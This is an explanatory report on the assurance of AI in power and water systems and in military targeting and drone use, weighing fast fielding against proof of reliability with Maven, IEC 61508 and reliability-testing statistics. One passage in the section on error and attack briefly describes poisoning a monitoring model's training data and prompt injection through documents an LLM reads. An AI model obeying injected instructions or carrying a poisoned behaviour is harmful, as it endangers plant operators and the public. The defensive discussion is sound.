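# AI in critical infrastructure and in support of soldiers: security, assurance and the trade between speed and reliability

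## What the AI does in infrastructure and in the armed forces, and what assurance means

Critical infrastructure (critical national infrastructure in Britain) means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger a country's safety or economy. The companies and public bodies that run these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict demand, spot faults and intruders, and advise control room staff. Armed forces use AI to help their personnel see, decide and act faster. This military use is often called warfighter augmentation, and a person remains responsible for the action. In both fields, people dispute how much evidence of reliability and security they need before they depend on such a system, and what they lose while they wait for that evidence.

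Mistakes do more harm here than in most office software. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note that a model that fails at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while an AI-enabled control system that fails at an electric or water utility may cut off power or water. They argue that American operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and they note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

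### The computers that run physical equipment

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and records. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller works out a command from the reading and a target value, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command. This changes the process, and the sensor measures again. In a water tower, for example, when the sensor reads a level below the set point, the controller starts the pump, which runs until the level recovers. Operators monitor the loop on a screen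 and can change the set point. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have a safety instrumented system alongside the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state, for instance by shutting it down, when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept the two systems physically separate so that a fault in the control system could not disable the safety system, though NIST notes that some newer designs let them communicate. If a model sends bad commands to the control system, the safety system can still prevent explosions and leaks, provided the model cannot reach it too. It does little to keep customers supplied, since a shutdown also causes an outage.

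OT is also old. NIST puts the usual life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Some plants run operating systems that the makers no longer patch, on hardware with too little memory for encryption or error logs. A waterworks often cannot install an update overnight and reboot, as an office can, because its process runs continuously. The owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, the vendor and the operator must both test the update first, and the system may need to be validated again.

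Failures can also spread. In NIST's example, a grid operator loses the microwave link it uses to monitor and control its lines. A large generator then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that stops refineries, water treatment and pipelines. Infrastructure operators can seldom try out new software and switch it off if it malfunctions, as an office ordinarily would.

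### Three roles in infrastructure

AI in infrastructure is used to forecast and optimise, to monitor and defend, or to control. These roles differ in how far an output gets through the system before a person looks at it.

The least worrying of these uses is forecasting and optimising. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning. Interconnection studies establish how connecting a new power plant or data centre would affect the grid. A wrong answer wastes time or money, but engineers have months to notice it. In a similar case, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is moving to AI-driven demand forecasts through a partnership with Google, according to a news item in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

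For monitoring, POWER Magazine describes an AI agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent searches 30 years of historical grid data and data from California's grid operator for signs of coming reliability problems, then writes a report for the control room. Operators still make every critical decision. The article recommends that utilities choose specialised tools over generic ones, so it is better evidence of the agent's purpose than of its performance. Monitoring also includes defence against intruders. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies in December 2025. They list threat detection across a utility's OT and office data among the uses of AI.

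In the controlling role, the AI's output goes to an actuator. The agencies report that this already happens on a small scale, with some modern controllers running lightweight, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a more ambitious effort, the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme that funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. There is little public sign that utilities go beyond supporting operators and let a learned model open and close breakers across a grid on its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, meaning that a person approves the action or can step in.

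The agencies find that the AI used near the machinery is mostly small predictive models that learn from sensor readings. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are used mostly in the business offices, and the agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A claim that AI is running part of a power company may therefore refer to a narrow fault detector or to a chatbot that summarises maintenance records, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities also hold back from wider use where they cannot audit a system's outputs. One expert cited there thinks few utilities could trace afterwards which data a system had used or why it acted as it did.

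### Helping soldiers perceive, decide and act

Military augmentation systems also differ in what they help people do, and some help them perceive. Image-recognition software marks vehicles in drone video so that an analyst does not have to watch all of it. Headsets such as the US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System overlay maps, night vision and the positions of friendly troops on a soldier's view. These systems influence many decisions without making them, because an analyst who relies on the marks may never look at a vehicle the software missed.

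Other systems, called decision-support systems, propose or rank options for a person to approve, such as possible targets, convoy routes or resupply plans. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best known. Chat assistants built on LLMs do more routine work of the same kind, such as summarising reports and drafting orders.

Drones that work with a crew are the main way AI helps armed forces act. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, uncrewed jets accompany crewed fighters. The pilot gives the drone a task, such as scouting ahead, and the drone flies itself.

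An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It differs from augmentation in who picks the target, regardless of how much of the flying is automatic or whether the software counts as AI. If an operator picks out a truck on a screen and a drone steers itself into that truck after losing its radio link, that is augmentation. A drone sent to search a valley and strike whatever emits a certain radar signal is an autonomous weapon, even if its signal matching is crude and decades old.

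The awkward case between these is a decision-support system that produces 100 targets, each of which an officer approves in a few seconds. Formally, a person selected every target, but no definition can establish whether the officer exercised any judgement. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which favours updating the Pentagon's existing definitions over starting afresh.

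### Assurance and the evidence for it

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what is required of it and stay within set limits. An operator who has used a forecasting model for a year without trouble will trust it, but if that year had no heatwave, the operator has no basis for trusting it during one.

The evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators judge the results against a need. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the system, as specified, serves its purpose when its intended users operate it.

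CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate the difference between verification and validation with a hypothetical operator that wants a model to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator will consider the model a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Verification would check whether the model meets requirements such as processing large amounts of plant data in near-real time. A model could pass that check and still be useless if its warnings were so vague or so frequent that the maintenance crew ignored them, and only validation would reveal this. The agencies want operators to start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic systems outside production with real hardware attached, and finally to the live plant.

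The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June for defence and intelligence agencies, defines the properties that the evidence should cover. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Property | Definition, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Image-recognition software built for desert daylight finds the vehicles it should, every day, in desert daylight |
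| Robustness | The system keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for | The same software still finds most vehicles in snow or smoke |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set | Engineers train a planning assistant to put low risk to civilians ahead of speed, and its plans change to match |
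| Controllability | People can monitor what the system does and what results, and correct it when needed | An operator sees a drone leave its assigned area and calls it back |

Reliability refers to stated conditions, so a claim of 99% accuracy means little without them. Steerability, the ability to shape what a system tries to do, is easily confused with controllability, the ability to intervene when it does something else. A drone with the right objectives is well steered, but its operators cannot control it while its radio link is down. None of the four definitions includes a number, so an official who accepts all of them can still ask for a month of testing or five years of it.

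### Error, attack and misplaced trust

A system can fail its users in three ways, each requiring different evidence. Suppose a model monitors a waterworks for leaks.

The AI may simply make mistakes. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of drift, in which the plant changes its process, the new readings no longer resemble the model's training data, and accuracy falls even though no one has changed the software. False alarms are also errors, and they can shut down a plant that is working properly. An LLM can also make up a plausible answer.

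Someone may also attack the system. An intruder could tamper with the training data or the model so that a certain kind of leak looks normal. If the system includes an LLM, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the LLM will read, a technique called prompt injection.

The third failure can occur even when the model performs as expected. The model misses one leak in 100, as its makers said it would, and the operator, who has stopped looking at the gauges, misses it too. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agencies add that staff who rely on the model can gradually lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

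A good score on ordinary test data is evidence only about the first of these. Attackers look for the inputs that the testers left out, so testing resistance to attack requires testers who behave like attackers. Over-trust shows up only if the test includes the people who will use the system, when they are as tired and busy as they will be in real use.

### Fielding speed and operating speed

People who argue about speed and reliability often mean different things by "speed". Fielding speed is how soon a new system or version reaches its users. Operating speed is how fast decisions are made once the system is in use.

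Most of the official pressure for speed concerns how soon AI systems enter service. The June memorandum calls for giving national security staff frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available) "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as putting speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is also meant to speed up adoption, by remedying a purchasing system that lags behind the technology. Fielding a system early brings its benefits sooner but leaves less time for testing, so some faults that a longer trial would have found appear in service.

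Faster operation leaves less time for a person to check each output. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but accepts that people may be too slow for some processes and that automatic controllers may be necessary. When a control loop completes a cycle in milliseconds, nobody can review a command, so all checking has to be done earlier or by another machine.

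Fast fielding and fast operation can therefore pull against each other, and reliability is hard to maintain when both are rushed. A protective relay, which trips a breaker when it senses a fault on a power line, acts without waiting for the control room. Utilities accept this because engineers have taken the time to test the design and its settings beforehand. An army can instead issue a barely tested planning assistant next week if an officer checks every plan it produces, but the checking then takes up much of the time saved in planning.

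There are four main positions on how to make these trade-offs. Some people want to field systems quickly because they think that delay also does harm and that developers learn most from systems in real use. Others want strong evidence of reliability and security before anyone depends on a system. Advocates of bounded use would accept less evidence at the start, provided that firm limits contain any failure and that operators have a fallback, a tested way to carry on without the AI. A fourth group would rule out some uses whatever the tests show, either because no feasible test could be good enough or because they think a machine should not make that decision at all.

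## The case for fielding quickly and learning in use

Fielding AI quickly and correcting it in service has been official policy in the US armed forces since 9 January 2026. That day Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. In his words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Supporters of this view accept that a system fielded early will have faults, but they think those faults will usually do less harm than waiting would.

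### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants to remove "blockers" including testing and certification, limits on data sharing, slow contracting and hiring, and the authorisation to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. He tells officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". At the launch Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, which means that slow testing counts as a danger to troops, as a faulty system does.

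The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace whatever the board waives. The board could restrict a system's use when it waives a test, but the strategy does not require it to.

Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the effort. Each has a single accountable leader who reports progress monthly.

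| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents support battle management, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation helps forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Developers turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
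| Project Grant | Intelligence | Commanders deter opponents with changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Three million staff get commercial AI models, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Offices learn how to build and deploy agents for routine work |

The strategy gave the projects six months to show first results to users. The department missed that deadline, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

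The Pentagon's digital and AI office must track how fast the projects deploy their systems and how long an operational cycle takes. It must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on those results. Most of the figures officials have since published cover use and time, which are easier to measure than the effect on a mission. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that under half of the department's employees were using AI, and that nobody had yet settled whether the work they produced with it was any good.

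The policy is less of a break with earlier policy than its language suggests. It is the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and the Biden administration's 2023 version also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new strategy is much more specific about how to achieve this.

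### Rivals, delay and the limits of the laboratory

The case for fielding AI quickly begins with competition between the United States and its rivals. Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". If China and Russia will adopt AI whatever the United States does, American troops will face it in battle anyway, and American restraint would only leave them with less AI of their own.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress a *Written Statement for the Record* in May (Stanley, 2026). It cites estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion or more in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. Those figures cover only government investment, and Stanley says private American spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025 alone. The statement also has no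 figures on how quickly Chinese forces put AI into service, which is what would decide a race in fielding. Stanley tells Congress that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding", and that their adversaries can win only by controlling the production of AI. If that is right, the United States may have more time to test than the strategy implies.

Defense One noted that Russia and China were both speeding up their own adoption of AI when the strategy appeared. Kane and Chaudhry welcome much of the Pentagon's effort to remove barriers but question whether being first decides the rivalry. They argue that the advantage goes to the military that integrates a technology most broadly, even if another fields it first.

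The next step in the argument is that delay leads to deaths. In a November 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, Hegseth proposed to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On this view, troops in danger are better off with an 85% solution now than with a perfect one that never leaves testing. Hegseth's example of the old way was a process that often took over 300 days to approve one requirements document, by which time the threat had changed. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said in September that software can still take 18 months to go from the first call for proposals to permission to run on the network. Stanley called the traditional way of working "the most risky course of action".

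This argument has some merit. Testers can point to the faults they found, but nobody records the soldiers whom a delayed system would have saved, so an organisation that looks only at its records will tend to wait too long. However, Hegseth was using the 85% figure for products that meet most of the requirements, such as a drone with less range than the buyer wanted. The drone's crew knows its range and can plan around it. Image-recognition software that is right 85% of the time is harder to plan around, because its users do not know which 15% of its answers are wrong.

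Supporters also argue that no laboratory can reproduce field conditions. A test range has no enemy who studies the system and changes tactics, and its users are seldom exhausted. Supporters add that even a good test goes out of date. Kane and Chaudhry accept part of this argument, since generative models change so often that testing once and deploying forever no longer works. They conclude that the Pentagon needs more capacity for evaluation, whereas Hegseth concludes that operators should get the system sooner.

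The best case for the claim that use reveals faults fastest is the early history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video. The team fielded its first algorithms in Somalia at the end of 2017. Special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, which draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project. A contractor worked with them, and they came to see that the software sometimes helped. During one live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. By the end of 2018 the software had reached over 60 sites and was improving.

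Stanley takes a broader lesson from those years. The engineers had assumed that better detection was the answer, but they found analysts switching between eight disconnected screens, which made even excellent detection of little use. They moved in with the users and rebuilt the tools around their work. A laboratory test of accuracy would not have uncovered that problem. But early fielding did little harm in Somalia because the troops could see for themselves that the software was bad and, since nobody yet depended on it, could unplug it and carry on as before.

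### Ukraine's drones

Stanley wants the Pentagon to follow Ukraine's model. Ukrainian industry makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each, but Stanley considers the low price less important than the ability to spot problems at the front and send out fixes fast enough to keep up with the war. For instance, when Russian jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the crew can tell the maker, who changes the radio or adds software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight. The next batch includes the change, and the Russians start working to counter it.

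The results are impressive. Hegseth said in November 2025 that drones accounted for most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, and PBS described an underfunded Ukrainian force using them to hold off a far better equipped Russian one. But Ukraine did not have the option of waiting, and it is hard to tell how much of this comes from fast iteration and how much from the number of drones.

Drones also suit this way of learning unusually well. A failed one costs little, the crew usually knows within minutes that it failed, and a replacement is on its way. Software that recommends targets gives much poorer feedback. If it mistakes a civilian building for a barracks, the missile still hits the building and the screen shows a successful strike. Someone has to investigate afterwards to find out who was inside. Not all Ukrainians are relaxed about this risk. One drone developer told Livingstone (2026),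 in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

American officials base most of their case on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how users carry out a strike with it. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, based on limits such as time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same program and then watches the result. Staff used to move this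 information by hand between eight or nine systems.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley told Congress in May that the number of Maven users had increased fourfold and the data its AI consumed each day had increased eightfold, and that staff now needed hours instead of weeks to synchronise targeting in the region. He concluded that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million people.

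Some of these figures are less precise than they look. Stanley also says in the same statement that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", but does not define when the timing starts or stops for either claim. The fourfold increase has no stated starting date. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that another Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. The gain in tempo also depends on the comparison. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

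The saving in labour is easier to believe. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 war with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS, which cites this result, also says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. CSIS infers this from the system's design, which lets people check the AI's labels, but it gives no error rates.

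### Better outcomes, or only more strikes

Nine months after the first strikes, the war was still undecided. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported in late November that Iran was attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

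This is poor evidence that Maven failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and targeting software cannot set a war's aims. No one knows how the war would have gone at half the tempo, and destroying air defences sooner may well have saved American aircrews. But the campaign weakens the case for using tempo as a measure of success. An official who tracked only users, data volumes and cycle time would have seen a triumph in April and had no reason to change that view by November.

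Faster targeting also exposed weaknesses in supply. Forces that find targets faster can use up their munitions faster, and Stanley asked in September whether the Pentagon's supply chains could sustain the pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years. Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and that it was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting them to logistics and procurement.

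The longest record on harm to civilians comes from Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses data from the monitoring group Airwars to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. If AI had made targeting more precise, one would hope to see that figure fall.

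Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Troops had also disconnected the early software, which makes it hard to blame Maven for what happened during that time. The figures are best read as not showing the benefit that advocates promised.

Shabibi's article describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven made no error in the narrow sense, because there was a vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. An organisation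 that does not establish the truth about such an attack cannot correct the system or the people who rely on it.

Stanley replies to such worries that militaries also killed people by mistake before they had AI of this kind. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Stanley argued in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that humans and machines both make mistakes, but should make fewer when each checks the other. Stanley added that the Pentagon was testing its algorithms diligently. The Department of the Air Force (2026) likewise promises faster assurance methods and "robust fallback mechanisms" alongside rapid adoption, so fielding quickly need not mean abandoning tests.

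The reply may be right, but to settle the question the Pentagon would have to publish how often its targeting was wrong before Maven and how often it is wrong now. It declined to give Breaking Defense even specific examples of what the system had produced in the Iran campaign. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis said that militaries that skip this check do not learn from their mistakes. There are signs of the same problem in peacetime. A 2025 report by Congress's audit office, cited by CSIS, found limited awareness across the Pentagon of what its experiments in joint command and control had taught. Supporters offer learning in use as the main benefit in exchange for less thorough testing, but that learning requires follow-up that the January strategy does not spell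 out.

### Defenders of infrastructure who cannot wait

A similar argument applies to defending power and water systems. AI is getting better at hacking them (Sabin, 2026), and a utility that spends two years evaluating a defensive tool faces attacks without it for those two years. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), promises to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. It directs agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and others get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

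Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) makes an AI developer's case for moving quickly. Since April the company had let about 50 organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, and they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June it added about 150 more organisations, including power and water providers. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use the time before then. The company sells such models, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the flaws are real. It also withheld the model from general release for lack of adequate safeguards against misuse, so only selected users got quick access, whereas Hegseth's 30-day rule applies to everyone.

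The argument from rivalry therefore applies to a waterworks, but only for cyber defence. The plant has no rival in scheduling pumps with AI, and if the manager waits a year for more evidence, the plant wastes some electricity. Even in cyber defence, finding flaws quickly is only part of the job. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now in verifying, disclosing and patching them, and this will affect a plant more than most organisations if it must schedule an outage before installing a patch.

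The claim that delay leads to deaths is weaker for critical infrastructure than for soldiers. A soldier without a working counter to drones is in danger today, whereas most waterworks already deliver safe water without AI. A new system has to improve on a process that seldom fails, and it can make that process worse.

Laboratory tests fall short for plants too, but plant engineers can connect a model to live sensor readings and compare its advice with what the operators do, while nobody acts on the advice. An army in combat often lacks this option. The engineers can continue the test through a summer and a winter. Pipes and pumps do not change their behaviour to defeat the model, although an intruder might.

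Learning from mistakes in service is the part of the case for fielding quickly that transfers least well to critical infrastructure. It works for faults that are frequent, visible and do little harm, such as a stream of false alarms. The faults that matter most at a waterworks may appear once in 20 years, during a flood, and they harm customers who never agreed to the trial. Operators would also need to keep the water running while they fixed the problem. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey, cited by an industry coalition, in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

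## The case for proof before reliance

Engineers who build reactor protection systems or airliner controls have long dealt with faults that appear once in decades and kill people when they do. In these fields, the maker must show that a system is safe enough before anyone relies on it, and a regulator can reject a system for lack of evidence without having found a fault. Supporters of proof before reliance want the same rule for AI wherever a failure would kill people or do irreversible damage.

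Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, is a leading advocate of this view. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers use a supposed race with China to justify dropping safety methods that the United States kept through its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Their example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. He also thought that engineers should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies for both measuring the risks of their systems and deciding which risks are acceptable.

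Starr's example is a better precedent for power stations than for weapons. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because advanced technology also protects a crew from the enemy. A general may reasonably accept a less reliable radar with a longer range, but someone must test it first so that the general knows how unreliable it is.

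Military testers have a practical reason to agree. Their operational tests establish whether a system works in realistic conditions, and programme managers often blame those tests for delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it exposes the unrealistic assumptions many programmes start from. GAO wants the Pentagon to change how it tests, with testers joining programmes earlier and testing in repeated cycles. Fielding a model early gains nothing if operators then work around it. Kane and Chaudhry say operators do this when nobody has mapped how a model fails, because they learn to distrust it.

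Some advocates would stop military use until the evidence exists. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* finds strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until its makers can give sufficient assurance. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until states require all such systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A moratorium on all military AI goes further than safety engineering would, because engineers match the evidence they require to the harm a failure could cause. A tool that orders spare parts would need much less evidence than one that proposes targets.

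### Integrity levels and the safety case

The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level according to how much the function must reduce the risk of harm. Suppose that, without protection, a waterworks would poison its customers with too much chlorine about once in 10 years. If the public will tolerate this once in 20,000 years, an automatic shut-off must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It can therefore fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

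| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a system that controls a process continuously, engineers set a target failure rate per hour instead. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), engineers in aviation and nuclear power set similar targets, tie them to the consequences of failure, and want to know in advance how a system will fail as well as how often.

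Software makes the targets harder to check. Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that developers therefore aim for a given SIL by using stricter methods, such as automatic code analysis and formal verification (mathematical proof that the code meets its specification). Nobody can say exactly how much reliability these methods achieve. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about how reliable a system must be if it was built using the practices for its level. The established methods that Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve therefore also lack sufficient evidence.

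Engineers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. At the waterworks, the claim would be that the shut-off fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands. The argument would be that this holds if the sensor detects excess chlorine, the logic responds correctly and the valve closes. The evidence for each step might include test results, a proof about the logic and the valve's maintenance records. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons the argument could fail, such as algae on the sensor.

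Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the term "safety case" while leaving out much of its substance. They say that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a public decision about risk should set the target first. A developer that sets its own target can choose one that its model already meets.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen a clean run want to know how large *p* could still be. By convention they rule out any value that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

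(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials. Reaching the bottom of SIL 1 takes about 30 clean trials, and reaching the bottom of SIL 4 takes about 30,000. One failure raises the 3,000 trials needed to about 4,700. If the developers then change the software, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

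For a system that runs continuously, the upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the number of failure-free hours. Demonstrating a rate below one in 10 million per hour therefore takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 3.4 years, but a maker with that many copies in realistic use has usually put the product into service already.

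Some targets are even stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, also from 1993, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to run a single copy for over a million years before they could expect to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would have to wait 114 years.

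Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The observer should think the program has a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours. To be much more confident in the program than that, the observer must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

Diminishing returns weaken the case for fielding systems early and repairing them in use. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system whose developers removed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so developers fix those and are left with faults that rarely cause failures. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the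 faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Testers can sometimes save time with a simulator. Butler and Finelli found that even extreme reliability can be demonstrated for systems that receive few inputs and take little time to test. Testers can now run tens of thousands of simulated demands on a shut-off valve. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had helped, but pointed out that confidence then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and correctly judges the system's responses. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, though others often attribute one to them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

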